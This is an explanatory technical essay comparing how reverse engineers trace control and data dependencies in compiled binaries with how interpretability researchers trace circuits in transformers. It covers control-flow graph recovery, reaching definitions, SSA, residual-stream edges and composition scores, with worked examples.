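# Tracing dependencies in compiled programs and in neural networks: control flow, data flow and circuits

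## Terms and two small examples

Dependency tracing means finding out which parts of a system produced a given output. Reverse engineers trace dependencies in compiled programs, usually because they have no source code. They may want to know what a piece of malware does with a stolen password, or which bytes of a network packet can crash a server. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability trace dependencies in neural networks, mainly transformers, the design behind current language models. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

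Analysts of compiled programs and of neural networks ask much the same question, which is where an output came from. The output might be a number that a program printed or the next word that a model predicted. A useful answer names only some parts of the system. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets a further goal for networks, that researchers should be able to understand small parts in isolation and still have the explanations add up to an account of the whole. Analysts of large programs have the same goal and started working on it about forty years earlier.

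### What a binary contains

A programmer writes source code in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into machine instructions. A binary is the compiled program without its source code. The translation loses information, as Abusabha and Hwang (2026) stress in their review *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*. Variable names, function names and comments mostly disappear, as does much of the type information (whether a number stands for a price, a letter or a place in memory). Conditionals and loops become jumps between instructions, and a structured record becomes arithmetic on memory locations. Shimane, Yoda and colleagues (2026) list these losses in *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* and add that the compiler's optimisations further obscure the source code, for instance by copying the body of one function into another.

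Balakrishnan, Reps and colleagues (2005) point out in *WYSINWYX* ("what you see is not what you execute") that computers execute machine code, not source code. Even when the source is available, analyzing it can therefore miss bugs that appear only in the binary.

Machine instructions work on registers and memory. A register is a slot inside the processor that holds one number, and ordinary code has at most a few dozen of them. Memory is a long row of numbered cells outside the processor, and a cell's number is its address. A typical instruction copies a cell into a register, does arithmetic on registers, or copies a register back into a cell. The processor runs instructions in order until it meets a branch, an instruction that can send it to a different place in the code. A conditional branch does so only if some condition is true.

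Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley (2010), in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, use a toy language whose state has five entries: the list of statements, the contents of memory, the values of the variables, the program counter (the number of the current statement), and the current statement. An assignment changes one variable and increases the program counter by one. A conditional jump changes only the program counter, and with it which statement comes next, leaving all variables and memory unchanged. A branch can therefore determine a program's result without itself modifying the value that the program returns.

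Program analysts distinguish two ways for one operation to depend on another. Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren (1987), in *The Program Dependence Graph and Its Use in Optimization*, explain both with two-line fragments. The first computes `A = B*C` and then `D = A*E+1`. Swapping the lines would make the computation of `D` use a wrong value of `A`. This is a data dependence, in which one operation uses a value that another wrote. The second fragment tests `A` and runs `B = C*D` only if the test succeeds. This is a control dependence, because `A` determines whether the assignment happens, though its value isn't used to compute `B`. In general, an operation is control dependent on a branch if one way out of the branch always leads to the operation and the other way may miss it. To find these dependences systematically, analysts draw a control-flow graph, a map of the program's possible jumps.

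### What a transformer contains

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from the stream by a linear projection (a weighted sum of its entries), computes something, and adds the result back in. The stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Its vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into a score for each possible next token.

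Layers come in pairs, each made up of an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel and move information between positions. Each head takes a weighted mix of the information at the current token and the tokens before it, transforms it, and adds the result to the stream at the current token. The weights depend on the text. An MLP layer works on each position separately. In its plain form, it multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the stream's size. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications are the neurons.

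Parameters are the entries of all these matrices. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model runs. Activations are the numbers that the model computes anew for each text, including the stream itself. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests thinking of the parameters as implementing algorithms that the network has learned, and of the activations as the intermediate steps.

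Many networks also contain gates, which are parts whose value multiplies or switches off another value. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, built transformer MLP layers out of gated linear units, an earlier design by Dauphin and colleagues. The layer computes two linear functions of its input, uses the sigmoid function to map one of them to values between 0 and 1, and multiplies the two element by element. Variants replace the sigmoid with other functions. In ReGLU, the gate is zero whenever its input is negative, so the number it multiplies contributes nothing. The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families of language models use the best-known variant, SwiGLU (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026).

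Attention heads can also have gates. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) tests gates at several places in the attention layer, including some with a single value for a whole head. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model of the same name that has a single-value gate on every head. The model takes a weighted sum of the stream at the current position, passes it through a sigmoid, and multiplies the head's entire output by the result.

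The last term is the feature, a direction or learned unit in the activations that researchers treat as one variable. In the simplest case, a feature is a single neuron, such as one that responds to cars in an image model. This case is less common in language models because many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things.

### Slices, taint, circuits, and two ways to be wrong

A slice is the part of a program that can affect a chosen value at a chosen point. Taint is a label that an analyst puts on chosen input data and that the analysis passes on to whatever the program computes from that data. A circuit is a subgraph of a neural network, made up of some components and the connections among them, that researchers consider responsible for a given behaviour. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for finding circuits, defines a circuit more strongly as the small mechanism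 that the model actually uses. Researchers can test whether a proposed circuit fits this stronger definition, for instance by replacing the output of every component outside it with zero or an average and checking whether the behaviour persists.

Any of these answers can be wrong in two ways. It can include dependencies that do not exist, which is called over-approximation. For example, an analysis that counts every value a line reads will report that `x` depends on `a` in the line `x = a - a`, though `x` is zero whatever `a` is. An answer can also miss dependencies that do exist, which is called under-approximation. If an analyst runs a program on ten inputs and records every dependency that shows up, the list will omit any dependency that appears only on an eleventh.

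Ferrante and colleagues note that working out the exact conditions under which an operation in a program runs is an unsolvable problem, and so is working out exactly which written value reaches which later use. An analysis can instead report all the possibilities, including some that never occur. The overview *Abstract Interpretation* explains that any tool for checking programs will, on some programs, fail to finish, omit possible executions as debugging tools do, or raise false alarms as static analysers do.

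Which error is worse depends on the task. Schwartz and colleagues describe a monitor that uses taint to detect attacks, where too much taint causes false alarms and too little lets real attacks through. For somebody trying to understand a system, over-approximation can give an answer that is correct but uninformative. Weiser (1981), who introduced slicing, observed that every program has at least one slice, the program itself. This slice is always correct but explains nothing, and the interesting slices are much smaller. The same is true of a neural network, since the complete network reproduces its own behaviour.

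### Olah's table

The comparison between the two trades is older than most of the methods on the network side. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, likened a network's weights (the bulk of its parameters) to compiled assembly instructions and its neurons to registers or variables. Their co-author Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, then took the comparison further in an informal note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). The note contains this table of correspondences, here with slightly fuller wording:

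| Regular computer programs | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Network parameters |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Network architecture |
| Program state or memory | Layer representation or activations |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

Olah uses the analogy mainly to make an argument about size. The number of possible inputs to a network grows exponentially with the number of entries in each input, so nobody can understand the network by going through them all. Programs have the same problem. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, and trying them all at a billion a second would take almost 600 years. But the program may be only six lines long, and a person who reads those lines knows what it does on every input. Olah calls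 code a "non-exponential description" of behaviour. A network's parameters are also a finite description of everything the network does, so in principle researchers could read them instead of listing inputs.

The qualifier "in principle" matters because a finite description can still be unreadable, and the largest language models had hundreds of billions of parameters when Olah wrote. He replies that operating systems are also very large and that people often do come to understand them. He adds that nobody should expect the job to be easier than reverse-engineering a large, complicated program. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he guesses that any interesting network is harder than the Linux kernel, while admitting that he does not know much about reverse-engineering ordinary software. The argument shows that the size of the input space is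 no reason to give up, but not that anyone will succeed in reading the parameters.

The last row of the table is important because the statement `y = x + 5` means nothing to a reader who does not know what `x` and `y` stand for. A reverse engineer has to work that out without names, after first deciding how to divide memory into variables. Researchers have to do the same with activations, which is harder. Memory usually comes in tidy units because these suit both programmers and hardware, whereas a single neuron only sometimes has a single meaning. It is also unclear what counts as a feature, the unit researchers are looking for. Olah considers defining a feature as a property of the input that people can articulate, but objects that this excludes features people do not understand. Defining it as any function of the input would include arbitrary mixtures such as "car and cat". He leans towards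 "whatever independent units the representation decomposes into", and admits that this is fuzzy.

In the talk, Olah also mentions that networks, unlike programs, have no source code: "The weights are the code". Training goes straight from an objective to parameters, so there is no original text to recover. This difference probably matters less than it seems to. Shimane and colleagues point out that decompilers, the tools that turn binaries back into something like source code, do not in general recover the original either. They reconstruct a readable program that behaves the same way.

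The table has no entry for branches or jumps, a more consequential gap that Olah does not discuss. In terms of the toy language of Schwartz and colleagues, a transformer has counterparts for the statements, the memory and the variables, but its program counter would only count upwards, because the layers run in a fixed order and all of them run on every input. (Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP blocks, are a partial exception.) The analogy therefore has no obvious place for half of what a program analyst means by dependence, namely whether an operation runs at all, and the closest equivalent in a network is a gate.

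### The example program and the example network

Two examples small enough to work by hand show the difference. The program takes two inputs, `a` and `b`, and uses three registers:

```
1   r1 = a
2   r2 = b
3   r3 = 2 * r1
4   if r2 is positive, skip line 5
5   r3 = 0
6   out = r3 + 1
```

A programmer would more likely have written "double `a`; if `b` is zero or less, use 0 instead; add 1". Compilers often reverse such a condition, so that the branch tests for the opposite case and skips the conditional code. With `a` = 3 and `b` = 4, line 3 puts 6 into `r3`, the branch skips line 5, and the output is 7. If `b` is -1 instead, line 5 runs and overwrites the 6 in `r3` with 0, so the output is 1.

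The network takes the same two inputs and computes

out = 1 + 2a · s(b), where s(b) = 1 / (1 + e^(-b)).

The function s is the sigmoid, which is close to 1 for large positive `b`, close to 0 for large negative `b`, and exactly one half at zero. This network is Shazeer's gated layer reduced to a single unit. One linear function of the input gives 2a, another gives `b`, and the layer multiplies 2a by s(b). The 1 represents a value already in the residual stream when the layer adds its result. The network is much simpler than a transformer because it has no tokens or attention, but the multiplication by s(b) has the same form as the gate on each attention head in Step 3.5 Flash.

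With `a` = 3 and `b` = 4 the sigmoid is 0.982, and the output is 1 + 6 × 0.982 = 6.89. With `b` = -1 the sigmoid is 0.269 and the output is 2.61. A few more values of `b`, with `a` still at 3, make the contrast clearer:

| b | Program | s(b) | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 0.982 | 6.89 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.731 | 5.39 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.502 | 4.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 4.00 |
| -1 | 1 | 0.269 | 2.61 |
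| -10 | 1 | 0.00005 | 1.0003 |

The program and the network give nearly the same output when `b` is a large positive or negative number, but they behave quite differently in between. As `b` falls from 0.01 to 0, the program's output drops from 7 to 1, while the network's output hardly changes.

In the program, `b` determines which of two formulas gives the output. If `b` is positive, the output is 2a + 1. Otherwise it is 1 and does not depend on `a`. The network uses the same formula throughout, and `b` only changes the number that multiplies `a`. Its output is 1 + 1.96a when `b` is 4 and 1 + 0.54a when `b` is -1. If `b` stays at -1 and `a` rises from 3 to 10, the program still returns 1, while the network's output rises from 2.61 to 6.38.

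We can also write the program as a single formula, 1 + 2a · h(b), where h(b) is 1 for positive `b` and 0 otherwise. The program therefore either adds the full 2a or ignores `a`. The network's sigmoid lies strictly between 0 and 1 for every `b`, so `a` always has some effect on the network's answer, however small.

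## Building the graph of possible dependencies

To find out which parts of a system produced an output, an analyst first needs a graph of the parts and the connections that could carry influence between them. For a program, the analyst starts with the control-flow graph. Its nodes are basic blocks, and its edges are the possible jumps between them. A basic block is a sequence of instructions that the processor enters only at the top and leaves only at the bottom. The analyst can derive control dependence directly from this graph, and also needs it to find data dependence, because a value can reach a later instruction only if some path leads there.

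The example program from the previous section has three basic blocks. Lines 1 to 4 form a block that ends with the branch, and lines 5 and 6 are blocks of one line each. Line 6 starts a new block because the branch can jump straight to it. The graph has edges from the branch to line 5, from the branch to line 6, and from line 5 to line 6. Only line 5 is on some paths but not others, so only line 5 is control dependent on the branch.

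This graph is easy to draw because the listing already shows where each instruction starts and where each jump goes. In a binary, the analyst starts with only bytes and must work out both.

### From bytes to basic blocks

On the x86 processors in most PCs and servers, instructions differ in length and nothing marks where one begins. *Deterministic Fully-Static Whole-Binary Translation without Heuristics* (Chen, McGowan and Franz, 2026) gives an example with the bytes B0 and C3. If the processor starts at B0, the two bytes form one instruction that puts the number C3 into a register, but if it starts at C3, that byte alone is the instruction to return from the current function. The example program can reach both starting points, so both readings are correct.

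Tools decode bytes in two main ways. A linear sweep decodes the code from start to end, one instruction after another. Recursive descent starts at the program's entry point and follows the jumps, decoding only what it can reach. *SoK* (Pang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) compared nine open-source tools on 3,788 Linux and Windows binaries, most of them built with modified compilers that recorded the correct answers. The linear sweep in the tool objdump found more than 99.9% of the real instructions on average, but it also decoded data as if it were code. In the encryption library OpenSSL, which stores a lot of data among its instructions, about 15% of the instructions it reported were wrong.

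Nearly everything that recursive descent decodes is real code, but on its own it missed 49% of the code on average, because it cannot follow a jump whose target it cannot determine. Tools search the gaps for byte patterns that usually start a function and resume decoding there. This increased code coverage by about 32%, though more than a fifth of the functions it added were not real.

Once the instructions are known, dividing them into blocks is routine. A new block begins after every jump and at every instruction a jump can reach. A direct jump contains its target, so its edge can be added immediately, and a conditional jump gets a second edge to the instruction after it. Jumps whose targets the program computes as it runs are harder to handle.

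### Jump tables, calls and returns

Compilers often translate a choice among many cases into a jump table, a list of code addresses in memory. Suppose `i` is a whole number that is never negative, and the program runs this:

```
1   if i is greater than 3, jump to 900
2   t = the number stored at address 5000 + 8 * i
3   jump to t
```

Memory from address 5000 onwards contains:

| Address | Content | Belongs to |
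|---|---|---|
| 5000 | 400 | this jump table |
| 5008 | 440 | this jump table |
| 5016 | 480 | this jump table |
| 5024 | 520 | this jump table |
| 5032 | 610 | another function's jump table |
| 5040 | 650 | another function's jump table |
| 5048 | text | an error message |

An analysis that accounts for the check on line 1 determines that `i` is 0, 1, 2 or 3 at line 2, so it reads four entries and draws edges from line 3 to 400, 440, 480 and 520. An analysis that misses the check also reads 610 and 650, which are valid code addresses too, and may stop only when it reaches the text. It then reports six targets, two of them false, and anyone who relies on the graph will conclude that `i` determines whether some code in an unrelated function runs.

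The tool radare2 looks for the check by searching the block just before the jump for a compare or subtract instruction, and takes that instruction's constant as the limit. When Pang and colleagues examined a sample of its wrong answers, just over half came from picking the wrong instruction, and in the rest the program limited the index by some other means. Ghidra, Dyninst and angr instead trace the index backwards and work out which values it can hold, but Dyninst and angr go back only a limited distance to save time. Several tools also discard any table that looks too large, so a missed check can lead to missing edges as well as false ones. For radare2 the cut-off is 512 entries, which made it miss 2,435 genuine tables in the test.

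Some computed jumps use no table. In another example by Chen and colleagues, the program takes the last two bits of its input, a number from 0 to 3, doubles that number, and adds the result to a code address. The jump can land on any of four instructions spaced two bytes apart. A tool that searches for a comparison and a table would find neither.

Indirect calls are harder still, because they call whichever function's address a register holds, and the program may have stored that address long before, in a distant part of the code. Ghidra handles the easy case, in which a fixed address flows into the call within the same function. In the 2020 test, it reported targets for 88,078 indirect calls, but only one target each for 87,947 of them, and Pang and colleagues describe these sets as incomplete. Better results require points-to analysis, which works out what each pointer may refer to.

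Tools also misidentify function boundaries. When a function ends by calling another function, the compiler often replaces the call with a plain jump, known as a tail call. A tool must then guess whether the jump leaves the function. Radare2 judges by the jump's distance, although the distances of ordinary jumps and tail calls largely overlap. Among the tools that try to detect tail calls, the share found ranged from 72% for Dyninst to 91% for the commercial tool Binary Ninja.

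Some functions never return, such as the one that ends the program. If a tool treats such a function as returning, it adds a false edge from the call to the bytes after it, which may be data or part of another function. This mistake accounted for 65% of the false instructions that Ghidra reported. A list of known non-returning functions helps only partly, because some functions, such as `error` in C, return only for certain arguments.

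### Why some edges will always be missing or false

Better engineering can reduce these errors but cannot remove them for every program. Suppose a program runs a long computation and jumps to address 2000 if the computation finishes. The bytes at 2000 are code if it finishes but may be data if it does not. Telling which they are in every such program would require deciding whether an arbitrary computation finishes. This is the halting problem, which no general procedure can solve. Chen and colleagues credit Horspool and Marovac with showing in 1980 that telling code from data is as hard as the halting problem on most computer architectures.

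An analysis must therefore risk missing edges or accept false ones, and the two errors are not equally serious. In *No Bit Left Behind*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the consequences for recompilers, tools that turn a binary into a new executable. If the graph lacks an edge, the new program runs correctly until execution has to follow that edge, and then it fails. A false edge makes the program larger but does not change what it computes.

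An analyst can inspect and reject the dependences that a false edge adds, but a missing edge can hide a whole region of code and every dependence inside it, with nothing in the graph to show that the region is absent.

### How much of the graph tools recover

Pang and colleagues measured edges inside functions separately from jump tables. The table gives their averages for Linux binaries compiled at O2, a common optimisation level. "Found" is the share of real edges or jump tables that the tool recovered, and "correct" is the share of its results that were right.

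| Tool | Edges found | Edges correct | Jump tables found | Jump tables correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyninst | 92.4% | 98.6% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Ghidra | 89.6% | 99.9% | 97.6% | 97.5% |
| angr | 95.0% | 94.9% | 70.1% | 89.2% |
| radare2 | 85.8% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 98.1% |

The results depend heavily on the compiler and its settings. With optimisation off, radare2 found only 43% of the jump tables, and the share of edges Ghidra found fell to about 84% on Windows binaries compiled at O2. The missing edges also cluster, because tools mostly miss them together with the code they connect. The tool versions tested date from 2017 to 2020, so the figures are a better guide to typical weaknesses than to current performance.

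More recent work uses machine learning for the hardest edges. In *DISA*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find the boundaries between blocks of memory, then passed those boundaries to an existing points-to analysis. This reduced the average number of possible targets per indirect call by a modest 4.4%.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Range Indirect Control-Flow Prediction in Stripped Binaries via Dual Virtual Hubs*, predict the graph's edges with a model that scores possible pairs of source and target for indirect calls, tail calls, jump tables and returns. Two artificial hub nodes let information pass between distant parts of the program. On indirect calls, the model reaches an F1 score (which combines the share of true edges found with the share of predicted edges that are correct) of 96.2%, against 90.2% for the best earlier model they tested. When source and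 target are more than four steps apart or unconnected in the initial graph, the new model scores 95.5% and the earlier one 82.5%.

These scores probably overstate how accurate the resulting graph would be. The test for calls and returns uses equal numbers of true and false pairs, and draws the false ones only from targets that a compiler-based analysis has ruled out. At the reported precision and recall for indirect calls, the model accepts about 3.4% of the false pairs. Liu and colleagues illustrate their test with a call that has 3 observed targets in a program of 1,000 functions, 990 of which the compiler-based analysis rules out. If the model accepted 3.4% of those 990, it would report about 34 false targets alongside the 3 real ones.

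Two teams from the University of California, Irvine, Chen and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, avoid prediction by brute force. They decode the binary from every byte offset and keep every reading that could be valid. Computed jumps look up their destination in a table when the program runs. Huang and colleagues translated all 12 programs of a standard benchmark this way, and all of them produced the right output. On average, the translated programs had about 50 times as many basic blocks as the originals, their files were 74 times as large, and they took 3.7 times as long to run. Huang and colleagues present this as a deliberate negative result. The slowdown is partly due to implementation, since Chen and colleagues use the same idea and match or beat the speed of the emulator QEMU.

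Such a graph is of little help to someone who wants to understand the program. The smallest benchmark program grew from 299 blocks to 19,556, and every return and computed jump may lead to any valid block.

### Counting the edges of a transformer

A researcher who studies a transformer has none of these problems, because the architecture specifies the graph. *MechRL* (2026) explains that every component writes to a shared residual stream that all later components read. Each component therefore has an edge to every component after it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers often use for such work.

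The model's design determines the number of possible dependencies. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. The residual stream starts with the embedding (the token's initial vector), and each layer adds 13 outputs. The heads in layer 1 can read only the embedding, those in layer 2 can read 14 earlier outputs, and those in layer 12 can read 144.

Each head reads the stream through three inputs. The query and key inputs determine which positions it attends to, and the value input determines what it copies from them. Researchers count these inputs separately because a component can affect which positions a head attends to without affecting what it copies, so a layer's 12 heads have 36 inputs. The MLP has one input and also reads the heads of its own layer, so it reads 13 outputs in layer 1 and 156 in layer 12. The model's final output reads the outputs of all earlier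 components.

```
heads    36 × (1 + 14 + 27 + ... + 144) = 36 × 870 = 31,320
MLPs     13 + 26 + 39 + ... + 156                  =  1,014
output   1 + 12 × 13                               =    157
total                                                32,491
```

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) gets the same total but breaks it down differently, with 28,512 of the edges running from one head to another. The total depends somewhat on which edges are counted. Some researchers draw a head's three inputs as separate nodes and add edges from them to the head's output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* leaves these edges out because cutting one amounts to removing the whole head.

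### Choosing the nodes

The researcher chooses what counts as a node, and the architecture then determines the edges. If each attention layer and each MLP layer is a node with a single input, GPT-2 small has 325 edges. That graph fits on a page, but it cannot show that two heads in the same layer have different functions. Researchers usually compromise by using individual attention heads and whole MLP layers as nodes.

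Neither choice distinguishes between positions in the text, although a head may matter at one word but not at another. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives each component a separate node at every token position, so the graph grows with the length of the text. For short sentences in which one person gives something to another, this raises the count to about 590,000 edges for GPT-2 small and 25.7 million for the larger Llama-3-8B.

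Neurons are finer still, though researchers use the word in different ways. The CircuitKIT toolkit by Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) can score an MLP either by the entries it reads from and writes to the residual stream or by its hidden units, which are typically four times as numerous. GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden units per layer, and pairing each with every hidden unit in later layers gives about 623 million possible connections, not counting those that involve attention heads. Finer nodes are useful for removing or retraining part of a model because they allow changes to individual units.

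Learned features are useful as nodes because they are often easier to interpret than neurons, but they are not part of the architecture, so researchers have to train a separate network to find them. The resulting dictionaries of features are large. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), a method for locating factual knowledge in a model, uses one with 426,000 features, and the limiting factor was the 48 GB of memory on its graphics processor. Most of the computing time went into patching, which means replacing an internal value with its value from another run and measuring the change in output. One experiment made 154,345 such measurements in 10.3 hours, or about four per second.

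At that speed, testing every edge of GPT-2 small once would take about two hours with heads and MLPs as nodes, 40 hours with separate positions, and almost five years for the connections between hidden units. The actual times would differ because *Circuit-Diff* makes a different kind of measurement, but the ratios between them would stay the same.

### Having every edge

The complete graph of a transformer looks a little like the brute-force graph of a binary, since both leave out nothing and explain little. The difference lies in the surplus edges. In the binary's graph, most of them are jumps that no run will ever make, and an analyst who could prove this would be right to delete them. In a standard transformer, every edge carries numbers on every run. (Mixture-of-experts models skip some blocks, but their architecture still lists all the possible edges.)

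In the example network with `a` = 3 and `b` = -10, the edge from `a` still adds 0.0003 to the output, whereas in the program `a` has no effect on the output. A program analyst has to find out which edges exist, while a researcher studying the network starts with all the edges and has to work out which ones matter, including whether 0.0003 is enough to count.

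## Matching writes to reads in registers and in the residual stream

To derive data dependences from the paths in a control-flow graph, the analyst has to find which earlier instructions may have written each value that an instruction reads. In a program, this mostly means tracking overwrites, because each write to a register replaces the previous value. The components of a transformer only add to the residual stream, so they never overwrite anything.

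### Reaching definitions

In compiler terminology, an instruction that writes a variable is a definition of that variable, and an instruction that reads it is a use. A definition reaches a point in the program if some path leads from the definition to that point without another write to the same variable. A write in between kills the definition.

The standard method for finding these, as the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign's *Global Dataflow Analysis* course slides set it out, starts by describing each basic block with two sets. GEN contains the definitions in the block that survive to its end. KILL contains the definitions elsewhere in the program that the block overwrites. The analysis then works out which definitions reach the start of each block (IN) and which reach its end (OUT):

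```
IN  = every definition in the OUT set of a block that can come directly before
OUT = GEN + (IN minus KILL)
```

The plus sign means that the two sets are merged. In the example program, lines 3 and 5 both write `r3`, so each kills the other. Writing a definition as the number of its line, the sets are:

| Block | GEN | KILL | IN | OUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines 1 to 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 5 | none | 1, 2, 3 |
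| Line 5 | 5 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 5 |
| Line 6 | 6 | none | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |

Line 6 reads `r3`, and two definitions of `r3` reach it, one for each outcome of the branch. The analysis does not evaluate the branch, so it reports both.

A loop makes the equations circular, because a block's OUT can affect its own IN. The usual algorithm sets every OUT to the block's GEN, then recomputes all the blocks until a pass changes nothing, a state called a fixed point. It always reaches one because the sets only grow and a program has a finite number of definitions. The example program has no loops, so one pass fills in the table and another confirms it. Each backward jump along a path can add one more pass. Real programs seldom have more than three on any path, so the slides give five passes as a rule of thumb.

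The results give the def-use chains, which link each definition to the instructions that may read it. The example has four links, from line 1 to line 3, from line 2 to the branch on line 4, and from lines 3 and 5 to line 6. Following them backwards from the output leads to lines 3, 5 and 1, but not to line 2, where `b` enters. `b` influences the output through a control dependence, which def-use chains do not record.

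The chains over-approximate the dependencies in any one run. *Towards Automatic Debugging of Computer Programs* (Agrawal, 1991) gives a program that writes `Y` in three different branches, depending on whether `X` is negative, zero or positive. All three writes reach the line that prints `Y`, but each run executes only one of them. Other chains match no possible run. If one branch writes a register only when `b` is positive, and a later branch reads it only when `b` is negative, the graph contains a path from the write to the read that no run can take.

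When an instruction writes through a pointer that may refer to either `X` or `Z`, the analysis has to count the write as a possible definition of both and cannot let it kill earlier definitions of either, so more definitions can reach later reads. Arrays cause the same problem because analyses usually treat a whole array as one variable, but a write to one element leaves the others unchanged.

### One name for each write

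A compiler with few registers will use `r3` for one purpose, and then for something unrelated as soon as the program no longer needs the old value. Static single assignment form (SSA) separates these uses by giving every write a name of its own. The end of the example program becomes:

```
r3.1 = 2 * r1
if r2 is positive, skip the next line
r3.2 = 0
r3.3 = φ(r3.1, r3.2)
out  = r3.3 + 1
```

The φ (phi) is placed where the two paths meet. It yields `r3.1` if execution skipped the assignment of 0 and `r3.2` otherwise. Processors have no such instruction, so compilers replace it with ordinary copies when they produce machine code.

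Every read now has exactly one definition, so finding it takes no analysis. SSA also needs fewer links. If three branches write a register and ten later instructions read it, there are 30 def-use chains, whereas SSA needs 13 links, three into a φ and ten from it to the readers. SSA does use more names. LLVM and GCC, two of the most widely used compiler systems, work on programs in this form.

### Writing by adding

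Each component of a transformer writes to the residual stream once at each token position, so each write can be identified uniquely, much as in SSA. But the writes aren't stored in separate places. Suppose a stream with three coordinates starts at (0,0,0), writer A adds (2,0,0) and writer B adds (1,1,0). The stream is now (3,1,0), and a component that reads the first coordinate gets 3. If A had written 2 to a register and B had then written 1 to the same register, the reader would have got only B's 1.

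In the equations above, KILL is empty for every component, so everything written earlier reaches every later reader. For GPT-2 small, reaching-definitions analysis therefore returns the complete graph of 32,491 edges that the architecture already implies. The analysis is informative for programs because they overwrite earlier values.

Suppose a writer C now adds (-2,0,0). The stream becomes (1,1,0) and the reader gets 1, as if A had never written. But A's 2 is still in the sum, and whether the reader depends on A is determined by how C computes its -2. If C adds -2 on every input, raising A's contribution from 2 to 5 raises the reader's value from 1 to 4. If C instead reads what A wrote and adds its negative, the reader gets 1 whatever A writes. C acts as a kill only in this second case, and only if the cancellation is exact. If C adds -0.9 times A's contribution, a tenth of it remains, and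 the reader gets 1.2 when A writes 2 and 1.5 when A writes 5.

Elhage and colleagues saw hints that trained models cancel earlier writes. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so they read a direction and write its negative. Some attention heads that mostly attend to the current token seem to do the same. The researchers call this a possible form of "memory management" and add that it may only happen on some inputs.

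Reusing space is useful because a model's components could together write to far more dimensions than the residual stream has. In GPT-2 small, the stream has 768 dimensions and each head can write to 64 of them, so the 12 heads of a single layer could fill it. The model has 11 other layers of heads, plus the MLPs. Elhage and colleagues calculate that in a 50-layer transformer, the first 25 layers together contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, as do the last 25.

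### Virtual weights and composition scores

Since writing and reading are both linear, we can calculate from the parameters how strongly a reader picks up a given writer's output. Elhage and colleagues multiply the reader's input matrix by the writer's output matrix and call the product the virtual weights between the two. These weights act like a direct connection, even when the components are many layers apart.

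In the example, let the reader be the row (1,0,0). Suppose A produces the number 2 and writes it along the column (1,0,0), while B produces the number 1 and writes it along (1,1,0). The reader has a virtual weight of 1 with each writer, so it gets 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3. A component that reads only the third coordinate has a virtual weight of 0 with both writers. These zero weights give a reason to delete the edges from A and B to that component, which the empty KILL sets could not.

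Virtual weights between two attention heads form a large matrix, and Elhage and colleagues reduce it to a single number, the composition score:

score = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖)

R is the read matrix, W is the write matrix, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. For the single directions in the example, it equals the absolute cosine of the angle between them. The reader's score is 1 with A and 1/√2 (about 0.71) with B.

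For a head that writes, W is its output-value matrix, the product of the matrices that determine what the head copies. A head that reads has three scores, one for each input. For the value input, R is the reading head's own output-value matrix. For the key input, R is its query-key matrix, which determines which positions the head reads. For the query input, R is the transpose of that matrix.

Elhage and colleagues computed all three scores for a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. The only scores that stood out were key scores between one first-layer head and a few second-layer heads. Most other pairs scored lower than random matrices would. The first-layer head mostly attends to the previous token. The second-layer heads are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. The connection makes sense because an induction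 head can find the token to copy only if each position carries a record of the token before it.

### Narrow channels between heads

The score worked much less well on larger models. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tried it on pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that earlier experiments had shown to interact. These pairs did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

To address this, Merullo and colleagues split each head into parts using singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple pieces that each read along one direction and write along one direction. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pieces. They studied prompts that mention two people, repeat one name, and stop where the other name belongs. On these prompts, certain "inhibition" heads keep a later "mover" head from attending to the repeated name, so the mover head copies the other name.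 When they scored the pieces separately, one piece usually scored far higher than the rest. In one inhibition head, the top piece scored five standard deviations above the average.

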